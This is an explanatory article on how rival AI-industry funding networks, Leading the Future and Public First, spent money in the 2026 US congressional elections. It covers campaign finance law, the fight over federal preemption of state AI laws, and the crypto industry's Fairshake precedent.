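# AI industry money in the 2026 congressional elections

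## How outside groups pay for US campaigns, and what the AI companies disagree about

In the 2026 midterm elections, two rival networks of political groups with money from the artificial intelligence industry spent tens of millions of dollars on races for the US House and Senate. Both wanted to influence how Congress regulates AI, and above all whether federal law should override state AI laws. One network, Leading the Future, gets most of its money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The other, Public First, has the backing of OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

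On 22 June 2026 the public radio network NPR put AI-focused spending on congressional races at $43.3 million so far, in a report that Michigan Public carried as *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Leading the Future had spent $23.5 million of that and Public First $16.6 million, which leaves about $3 million for everyone else. NPR took the totals from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign money. (Anthropic is a financial supporter of NPR, as NPR disclosed in its July update, WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).)

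The two networks had not yet spent most of their money. They said they had raised more than $200 million between them, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). The June totals also look smaller next to the $50.9 million that OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent lobbying Congress in 2025.

NPR calls the election fight between the OpenAI and Anthropic camps a "proxy war". The two companies compete for customers, staff and investors, and they disagree about regulation. People on each side fund groups that are legally separate from the companies and that fight over candidates. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the tech industry, told NPR that the antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The phrase "proxy war" implies more control than either company admits to. OpenAI denies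 directing Leading the Future, and Anthropic says that nobody may use its gifts to elect candidates.

### Super PACs and the 2010 rulings

US law strictly limits donations to candidates but is permissive about outside spending on their races. In 2025–2026 an individual may give a candidate $3,500 per election, according to *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects campaign finance reports and enforces federal campaign finance law. A corporation may not give a candidate any of its own funds. It can set up a political action committee (PAC), but the PAC has to raise its money from people such as executives and shareholders, and can give each candidate at most $5,000 per election, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024).

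Two court rulings in early 2010 greatly expanded outside groups' ability to fund campaigning. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a film about Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it on cable during the 2008 presidential primaries, when the law barred corporations from paying for such broadcasts. The Supreme Court struck down the ban on 21 January 2010. According to the FEC's summary, the Court accepted that gifts to candidates can buy favours, but held that independent spending does not "give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption".

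Nine weeks later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can contributions to groups that only spend independently. It struck down the contribution limits for such groups but upheld their reporting requirements, according to the FEC.

The result was the super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Individuals, companies and unions can all give to one, but foreign nationals and federal contractors cannot, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. The contractor ban covers any AI company with a federal contract, but its executives can still give their own money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, have each put $25 million into Leading the Future, according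 to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Each man's contribution is more than 7,000 times the most he could give to one candidate for one election.

Super PACs spend the money on independent expenditures, such as advertisements and mailers, which openly call for a candidate's election or defeat and are made without consulting any campaign or party. Under the rules in the FEC's *Making independent expenditures*, a group may still use anything public, including a candidate's own website and interviews. It may also ask a candidate about positions on legislation, as long as the answer does not touch on campaign plans. An AI industry network can therefore legally find out where a candidate stands on state AI laws before it decides whether to spend a million dollars.

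On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. The ruling did not allow super PACs to coordinate their spending with candidates. In *Coordinated Party Expenditures* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects that the practical effects may be larger in 2028 than in 2026.

Critics reject the premise of the 2010 rulings. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter rules, argues in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that a super PAC's presence or absence can determine who mounts a viable campaign and how the winner later votes on matters affecting the donor's business. The Supreme Court held in 2010 that the First Amendment does not let the government restrict political speech because of the speaker's wealth or corporate form. Whether the AI money changed votes, in elections or in Congress,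 is a separate empirical question.

### What the public can see, and when

Voters learn quickly how much a super PAC spends. Until the 20th day before an election, a group must report within 48 hours once its independent expenditures on a race reach $10,000. After that, it must report within 24 hours once they reach $1,000, according to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*.

Donors' names become public more slowly, in quarterly or monthly reports. The FEC's calendar set 20 July as the deadline for the July monthly reports, which cover June. If a donor gave in early June to a super PAC that files monthly, and the super PAC spent the money on New York's 23 June primary, the public would learn the donor's name almost four weeks after the vote.

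Each advertisement must carry a notice of who paid for it, but the notice names only the committee, not the people behind it. "Jobs and Democracy PAC" is part of the Public First network and "American Mission" is part of the Leading the Future network, but neither name suggests a connection to AI. A lower court in the SpeechNow case had worried that wealthy donors would hide behind "dubious and misleading names".

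Some donors are never named publicly. A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the tax code, is a "social welfare" nonprofit. It may lobby without limit and may campaign as long as campaigning is not its primary activity, according to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a Congressional Research Service report. It reports its large donors to the tax authorities, who generally keep the names from the public. If the nonprofit then gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing lists the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's donors.

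| Recipient | Most an individual may give | May a company give? | Does the public learn the donors' names? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | $3,500 per election | No | Yes |
| Traditional PAC | $5,000 a year | No, but it may pay the costs of running its own PAC | Yes |
| Super PAC | No limit | Yes, unless it is a federal contractor or otherwise barred | Yes, but often only the name of a nonprofit |
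| 501(c)(4) group | No limit | Yes | Generally not |

Each AI network has a nonprofit of this kind (Public First Action and Build American AI), but the method is older than either group. The four main super PACs that help the two parties in House and Senate races took in $197.7 million from allied nonprofits between January 2025 and June 2026, according to Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors*.

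The $43.3 million understates the effort because it leaves out some of the nonprofits' advertising. An ad that praises a national AI law but never urges a vote for or against anyone is not an independent expenditure. In 2025, Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign of roughly this kind, supporting a federal law that would override state laws.

Enforcement was limited in this period. The FEC needs a quorum of four members to enforce campaign finance law, and in December 2025 it had fewer. The law still applies without a quorum, and the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases, according to Garrett's (2025) report for Congress. A Senate committee advanced two nominees only on 1 December 2026, four weeks after the election (Greenwood, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, 2026).

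### Why primaries are cheap

In a primary, voters choose a party's candidate. In most of the country the primary matters more than the general election in November, because most House seats are safe, meaning that one party is almost certain to win the seat. In February 2026 the Cook Political Report, an independent rater, rated only 18 of the 435 House races as toss-ups, according to NPR's *Only a fraction of House seats are competitive* (2026). By May more than 90% of seats were relatively safe, partly because states had redrawn their districts at President Trump's urging, according to NPR's *How single-party primary elections are reshaping Congress* (2026).

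Few people vote in these decisive contests. Cerrone (2026), in *Primary Voters Elect Most of Congress. They're Not Like Most Americans*, calculates that primaries settled 87% of House races in 2024 and that 7% of voting-age Americans voted in them. Cerrone's organisation, Unite America, campaigns to replace party primaries, so it has a stake in the finding, but the arithmetic is simple. Unite America's *Blue Voters Red Voters* puts the count at 18.1 million voters out of 260 million adults, or roughly 48,000 voters for each seat settled this way. A million dollars of advertising in such a primary is about $21 per voter, and in November the same sum would have to reach several times as many people. Primary candidates also share a party, so voters cannot use the party label to tell them apart.

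A second reason to spend in primaries is to influence sitting members. Nick Troiano, who runs Unite America, told NPR that the only threat to a member's re-election is a challenger from the party's own flank. A network that has shown it can help or hurt someone in a primary may not need to spend again to get members' attention. White thinks this is much of the point, because one new House member will not have much effect on AI law, but the winning side can use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates". Katie Harbath, a consultant who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, was less sure it would work and called the spending "a real experiment".

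### Preemption

The main issue at stake is preemption, which is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Suppose a state requires AI developers to report a serious safety incident within three days, and Congress then passes a law that gives them thirty. If the federal law is a ceiling, it voids the state's rule, and developers everywhere have thirty days. If it is a floor, developers everywhere must report within thirty days, but the state can keep its three-day deadline. Congress could also forbid states to regulate AI without passing any rules of its own, which would leave developers with no duty to report. People who say they are "for" or "against" preemption often have different versions in mind.

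Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, told CNBC that the network wants a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI". At its launch it promised to work "at the federal and state levels", according to a release published by Georgia CEO, *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). Within months its advocacy arm was spending millions to argue for a "uniform national approach", as Gizmodo reported in *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*. Its allies call the alternative a "patchwork". An early advertisement against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, attacked a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". The worry is that a company serving the whole country would have to satisfy many different laws.

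An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) replies that this "bears little resemblance to reality", because the states that have acted are in effect setting national standards. New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI developers to report safety incidents and publish their safeguards, offers some support for that view. The governor had lawmakers weaken the act's reporting duties and penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. But the similarity of a few state laws doesn't guarantee that other states will pass similar ones.

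When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to Public First Action in February, it described their shared aim as "opposing preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards", which would leave state laws in force until then. It also listed transparency from the leading developers, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks as priorities. Anthropic added that such policies would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. They would do the same to its competitors, so its position is no more disinterested than that of investors who want lighter rules for the companies they own.

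The two positions are closer than the advertising makes them appear. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that with a comprehensive federal approach "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order". Vlasto denied that Leading the Future opposes state laws as such, and pointed to the group's support for the final, weaker version of the RAISE Act.

The two camps disagree about how strong the federal standard must be, which phrases like "adequate safeguards" and "consistent framework" leave open, and about what should happen until Congress agrees on one. Overriding state laws before then may leave developers without AI-specific rules for years, while waiting would leave them subject to whatever the states pass. Each camp considers the other's interim approach dangerous. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws is "going to be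 the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the party's House commission on AI, saw "bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing".

### Why both camps fund both parties

Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to clear the Senate's procedural hurdles, so a majority party with fewer than 60 seats still needs votes from the other party. A network that elected only Republicans or only Democrats could not expect to pass the AI law it wants. Leading the Future has said its main goal is to elect candidates from both parties who support a federal policy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026). It supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. Public First is set up the same way, with Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20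 million into AI policy fight* (February 2026).

Forty-one senators can block a bill. If Public First only wanted to stop a weak federal law from overriding state laws, it would need far fewer allies than Leading the Future needs to pass one. Public First needs 60 votes only because it also wants to pass a strong federal law.

### Who the donors are

News reports often call the two sides "OpenAI" and "Anthropic", but "OpenAI" does not accurately describe who gave the money. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, states that the company had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign. It adds that Brockman and his wife Anna gave to Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI, but it has many other holdings and its own views on AI law. The Campaign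 Legal Center nonetheless lists OpenAI among the companies and individuals that gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated groups.

The separation is less clear than OpenAI's statement suggests. Transformer reported that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, had advised on setting up Leading the Future. It also quoted a text message from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, naming OpenAI as one of four entities that funded the project. Leamer later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that Lehane has no current involvement. Leamer's messages are evidence of how one insider saw the arrangement, but no record of a payment has surfaced.

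Anthropic's donations come from the company itself. When it announced a second $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". This does restrict how the gifts are spent, but money for education can free other donors' money for campaign advertisements. Public First Action does not name those other donors, so outsiders can see how much it passes to its super PACs but not whose money it was.

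## 2024 and 2025: the crypto industry's example and the first fights over state AI laws

The AI networks copied their design from the cryptocurrency industry. In the 2024 elections, Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, funded two sister committees, Defend American Jobs for Republicans and Protect Progress for Democrats. The three made $133 million in independent expenditures, according to the FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2025). Some of the same people are involved. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, was Fairshake's spokesman. Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's largest funders, along with the crypto exchange Coinbase and the payments company Ripple. Chris Lehane, the OpenAI executive who reportedly advised on setting up Leading the Future, joined Coinbase's board in 2024. The Campaign Legal Center says the AI donors are "closely tracking" the crypto model, and Bloomberg Government's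 *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) had reported much the same in February.

### How Fairshake spent its money

Crypto had a bad reputation in Washington when Fairshake registered in 2023. The industry's biggest donor in the previous election had been Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud. CoinDesk's *Fairshake* (2024) reports that a third of Congress had taken money from him and other FTX executives. By December 2023, eleven months before the election, the new group's three committees had announced $78 million, according to FactCheck.org's *Fairshake* (2024), so members of Congress could see how much money there was before they knew where it would go.

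Fairshake's first big attack came in February 2024, when it spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a House Democrat running for an open Senate seat in California. It reportedly saw her as a future ally of Elizabeth Warren, the Senate's best-known critic of crypto. Porter came third with about 15% of the vote, roughly half the share of either candidate who advanced, so the ads probably didn't cost her a place on the November ballot. The industry still took the result as proof that attacking its enemies worked, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto's Political Money Cannon Still Has Millions to Deploy* (2024). Fairshake also spent $2 million against Jamaal Bowman and $1.4 million against Cori Bush, two other House Democrats, and later claimed partial credit when they lost their primaries.

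Bowman and Bush also faced much heavier spending from the super PAC of AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobby. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* found AIPAC-linked money in 61 of the 65 races that Fairshake's network entered. Some of that overlap may be trivial, because the count includes donations from AIPAC's own employees. But in the 29 races where the main Fairshake committee spent its $40.7 million, AIPAC-linked money totaled $32.1 million, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two.

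A former Coinbase employee said Fairshake had almost no interest in explaining crypto to anyone. "It's about hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection," the employee told the journalist Charles Duhigg, as quoted in Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024). The threat alone may have swayed both Senate candidates in Nevada, who added pro-crypto language to their websites. The crypto super PACs stayed out of that race. Bloomberg reported that Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen described the message to lawmakers as "Support us and we'll stay out of your race".

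Votes in Congress are weaker evidence of the same effect. In May 2024, three months after the attack on Porter, 71 House Democrats helped Republicans pass a bill setting rules for crypto markets. CoinDesk points out that they knew Fairshake was watching and had millions to spend. Some of the 71 would have voted for it anyway, and there is no good way to tell how many.

Fairshake spent far less on most races than it had on Porter's. The five most expensive races took about $74 million of the industry's money, according to Molly White's tracker, Follow the Crypto. That leaves roughly $59 million for some 60 other races, or about $1 million each. The network backed similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Excluding the Ohio Senate race, its Democratic committee spent about twice as much as its Republican one. But Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who had given to Fairshake, called the decision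 to back a Republican in Ohio "short sighted and stupid" and said he would stop donating.

Axios' *No crypto talk in the election ads crypto paid for* (2024) reviewed 59 of the network's ads from September and October and found that none mentioned crypto. Ads in Michigan praised Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat running for the Senate, on border security, and ads in South Carolina warned about China. Matthew Erickson, a partner at a political messaging firm, told Axios that this is ordinary practice, because an industry that spends on elections wants its allies to win and doesn't need to persuade voters of its legislative aims.

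### The Ohio Senate race

About 30% of the $133 million went to one contest, the 2024 Senate race in Ohio. Sherrod Brown, the Democratic incumbent, chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had long criticized crypto. Fairshake announced in March 2024 that it would target him, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026). Follow the Crypto's *Ohio Senate election* records that Defend American Jobs then spent $40.1 million supporting his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno. Moreno was a car dealer who had also founded a blockchain company, but the ads were about subjects such as family, energy and Social Security.

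Moreno beat Brown 50.1% to 46.5%. Defend American Jobs said in a statement, "Thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (Dennis, 2024, *Sherrod Brown ousted in Ohio as Republicans flip Senate seat*).

There is some evidence for the claim. Brown had been six points ahead before the crypto money arrived, according to Bloomberg. The advertising tracker AdImpact put spending on the general election at $483.4 million in *In Review '24* (2024), then a record for any race below the presidency. Republicans outspent Democrats by $18.8 million, but without Defend American Jobs they would have been outspent by about $21 million.

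But the crypto money was only about 8% of the total, and Democrats still aired some 18,000 more broadcast ads than Republicans. Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points the same day, so Brown ran well ahead of the rest of his party but still lost. Dennis attributes the result to Trump's support for Moreno and to anger about migration and inflation. Moreno won by 3.6 points, so the money could have mattered, but nobody has shown that he would have lost without it. Vlasto's account changed a little. In 2025 he credited the voters, who had "sent a clear message" about Brown's agenda, according to The Land's *Crypto spent millions to defeat Sherrod Brown and elect allies* (2025).

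Brown seems to have taken the threat seriously. When the former senator ran again in 2026, Axios reported that he had softened his position on crypto, and Republicans worried that Fairshake might leave him alone.

### The 91% win rate

Fairshake claimed to have won 91% of its races in 2024. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributes this to a "back the winners" strategy of spreading small sums over races that a group's candidates would have won anyway. Vlasto had similarly told CoinDesk that the plan was to pick races a pro-crypto candidate would win. The network spent nothing against Warren, whose Massachusetts seat was out of reach. Since most House seats are safe, a group that gave only to favourites could win 91% of the time without changing any votes. Fairshake reported a similar rate for 2026, even though Brown won that year.

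Whether Fairshake caused its victories may not have mattered much to donors in other industries. The group ended 2024 with about $103 million in hand or promised for the next elections, and in July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, a law on stablecoins (crypto tokens that stand in for dollars), with votes from both parties. Faryar Shirzad, Coinbase's policy chief, doubted that other industries could repeat crypto's success, because crypto also had grassroots supporters. AI companies had no equivalent following, but they had a pressing reason to try the same approach.

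### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, those costing more than $100 million to train. According to the official summary of the final text, carried in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely before training it. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It would have needed an outside audit every year from 2026 and had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could sue. The bill also protected whistleblowers and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

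The bill's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Elon Musk, who owns an AI company. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic first asked for changes. Lawmakers then dropped a proposed state regulator and a requirement that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Anthropic tentatively supported the amended bill in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026).

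The state senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). Opposition grew over the summer. At the end of August the Assembly passed the final version by 48 to 16 and the senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting (Newsom, 2024). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had backed the bill, called the veto "a setback for responsible AI development" in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill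 SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly thanked Newsom (van der Watt, *California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 AI safety bill*).

The companies' victory was short-lived. Newsom had also written that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill from Wiener that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An industry that fights state bills one at a time has to do so every year, in every state with an interested legislator, while a single federal law could end all of those fights.

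### The moratorium of 2025

House Republicans tried to pass such a law in May 2025. They added a clause to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill, that would have barred states and cities from enforcing their laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems for ten years. The clause exempted criminal laws and general laws that treat AI like anything else. It would have preempted the state laws without putting federal rules in their place.

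The House passed the bill with the clause in it on 22 May, by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had.

Republicans chose a budget bill because it can pass the Senate by a simple majority, without the 60 votes that most legislation needs. But every provision in such a bill has to affect federal spending or revenue, and a plain ban on state laws does not obviously do that. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband money. States that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

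Much of the resistance came from Republicans. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the House version, and 17 Republican governors wrote against the Senate's. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to cut the ban to five years and to exempt some laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses. She abandoned the deal the next day, saying it would still let technology companies exploit children and artists.

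On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The moratorium had more support than the count suggests, since Cruz also voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. Even so, its backers had failed to find a simple majority in a Senate their party controlled.

### The defence bill and the executive order

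The White House kept looking for ways to limit state AI laws. Its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to send AI-related funding. In November Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill. Because Congress passes that bill every year, it can carry measures that would fail alone. Trump endorsed the idea on 18 November and called for one federal standard. Six days later Leading the Future's advocacy arm launched its $10 million advertising campaign for such a standard.

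Unlike the budget bill, the defence bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and some Republicans again objected to preemption. Steve Scalise conceded in early December that the bill was not the right place for it, and the final text, released on 7 December, left it out.

Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws four days later. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, for instance on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the laws it considered onerous, and states with laws on the list could lose some broadband money. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems.

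An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot strike down a state law, so states could go on enforcing their rules unless a court stopped them or Congress overrode the rules. The order therefore directed the president's advisers to draft a preemption bill. The bill was to leave in place state laws on child safety, most data-centre matters, and the states' own use of AI. These exceptions were broader than those in the House's original clause, perhaps because concerns about child safety had done so much to defeat the moratorium.

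### Did Anthropic provoke Leading the Future?

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, eight weeks after the 99–1 vote. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks the launch was a direct response to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI legislation. If Anthropic had not tried to advance state laws, Kovacevich told Rogelberg, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily."

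Some evidence supports this. Anthropic had broken with most of the large developers over SB 1047. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against the ten-year moratorium, three months after OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules. State bills are harder to dismiss as the work of people who do not understand the technology when a company with Anthropic's money and expertise opposes blocking them.

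The timing fits less well. Wiener's bill, SB 1047, passed the state senate by 32 to 1 before Anthropic supported it. Anthropic had not endorsed New York's RAISE Act when legislators there passed it in June 2025, and it endorsed SB 53 only in September, after Leading the Future had launched. Andreessen Horowitz had opposed SB 1047 from the start and had been funding Fairshake since 2023, so it had a motive and a tested method regardless of what Anthropic did. The state laws, and Congress's failure to override them, seem a more likely cause of Leading the Future's creation. Anthropic's position better explains why the group soon had a well-funded opponent.

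## August 2025 to July 2026: two rival networks are built

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future registered with the FEC as a super PAC on 15 August 2025. Its arm that backs Republicans, American Mission, registered on 20 August, and its arm that backs Democrats, Think Big, registered on 15 October. These dates come from a complaint that the Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed against the two arms in May 2026.

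Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run the network. Moffatt co-founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy, and was a senior adviser to Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Vlasto, the Fairshake spokesman, previously worked for the New York Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. On its website, American Mission, the network's Republican arm, promises to back Republicans who "champion a pro-innovation, pro-AI vision" and oppose those who do not. Think Big, the Democratic arm, makes an almost identical promise about Democrats. Building the Future, a late addition to the network that supports candidates who favour data centres, began advertising only in mid-October 2026.

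The network wants one national framework for AI, but it is also active in state politics. Jenkins (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that the network had endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures in eight states by August 2026. Moffatt said it did so because states "play a critical role in getting this right".

Four people gave almost all of the money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million on 22 August 2025, a week after the super PAC registered, and the same amount again on 11 February 2026. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million on 12 September 2025. Brockman later cancelled a second gift. The four donors' gifts total $75 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in Molly White's tracker of tech industry spending.

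The other named donors gave far less. Ron Conway, the investor who had broken with Fairshake over the Ohio Senate race, gave Think Big $500,000 in October 2025. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, gave American Mission $250,000 through Lonsdale Enterprises. Perplexity, an AI search company, gave Leading the Future $100,000. The law bars government contractors such as Perplexity from giving to super PACs, but the money came from Perplex AI, a technically separate entity, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

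### Announced money and reported money

Leading the Future has announced raising far more money than its filings show. At the end of January 2026, it said the network had raised $125 million and held $70 million in cash, according to the Washington news site NOTUS. Its FEC report for 2025 lists $50.3 million in receipts (Leading the Future, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) counted $50.8 million for the super PAC and its affiliates combined.

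Some of the difference may be gifts to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors. But if the network had raised $125 million and had $70 million left, it must have spent $55 million in under five months. Its super PACs had spent less than $2 million by then, apart from transfers to one another, and Build American AI's advertising campaign had a budget of $10 million, so the $125 million probably included pledges.

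The same figure appears in the Campaign Legal Center's complaint for a different reason. The complaint lists $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz and $50 million from their firm, Andreessen Horowitz. It almost certainly counts the same $50 million twice, because these entries add up to $100 million, while Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which uses FEC data, put Leading the Future's total receipts at $75.5 million at the end of March. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation, appears to make the same mistake.

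Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported that the network's own figure had grown to more than $140 million by mid-April. Named donors account for about $76 million of that. The rest is either money Build American AI raised or money that had not yet arrived.

### Public First

In November 2025, two former House members, Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma and Republican Chris Stewart of Utah, announced Public First as a counterweight to Leading the Future. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. Public First Action, the nonprofit above both PACs, says it supports state and local legislatures' work on AI and opposes federal efforts "to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards".

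Leading the Future is a super PAC that gives money to a nonprofit. Public First Action is itself a nonprofit that gives money to super PACs, so it can keep many more of its donors secret.

Public First Action's fundraising totals are also self-reported, and no FEC filing exists to check them against. In April Carson told Axios that the group had more than $50 million in cash. On 30 June it announced that it had raised over $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Both networks had spent heavily in New York's primary, which fell within those ten days, and the organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's spending. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million. If so, other donors had given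 about $60 million, and the public does not know who most of them are.

People who gave directly to the network's super PACs do appear in FEC reports. The largest gift was $1 million to Public First PAC from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in May 2026. Earlier donors included Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave Public First PAC more than $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. OpenAI employees therefore helped pay for the campaign against the rival network, which their company's president was funding.

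| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Leading the Future | $25 million | Half in August 2025, half in February 2026 |
| Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million | Half in August 2025, half in February 2026 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | September 2025 |
| Perplexity, through Perplex AI | Leading the Future | $100,000 | 2025 |
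| Ron Conway | Think Big | $500,000 | October 2025 |
| Joe Lonsdale, through Lonsdale Enterprises | American Mission | $250,000 | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | Half in February 2026, half in July 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Public First PAC | $1 million | May 2026 |
| Michael Cohen | A Public First super PAC | $500,000 | By March 2026 |

### Can Anthropic's gifts pay for election campaigns?

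Anthropic says that neither gift can be spent on elections, but it took five months to say so in full. When it announced the first $20 million on 12 February 2026, it wrote that Public First Action would "support public education about AI" and promote safeguards, but did not mention any restriction on election spending. Reuters reported the same day that Anthropic would spend the money "to back U.S. political candidates", and several other outlets, including Transformer, assumed much the same.

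The restriction became public in April. Transformer had asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, and a spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". Neither the company nor Public First Action had corrected the earlier reports, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

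Anthropic described a wider restriction when it announced the second $20 million on 21 July. It said neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate "for federal, state, or local ...".

In February Public First Action was backing Marsha Blackburn, the senator who had led the vote against the moratorium, for governor of Tennessee. Because that is a state office, the restriction Anthropic described in April would have allowed its money to support her, but the one described in July would not. Either the first gift always carried the wider restriction and the spokesperson mentioned only part of it, or Anthropic tightened the terms later. The gift agreements are not public.

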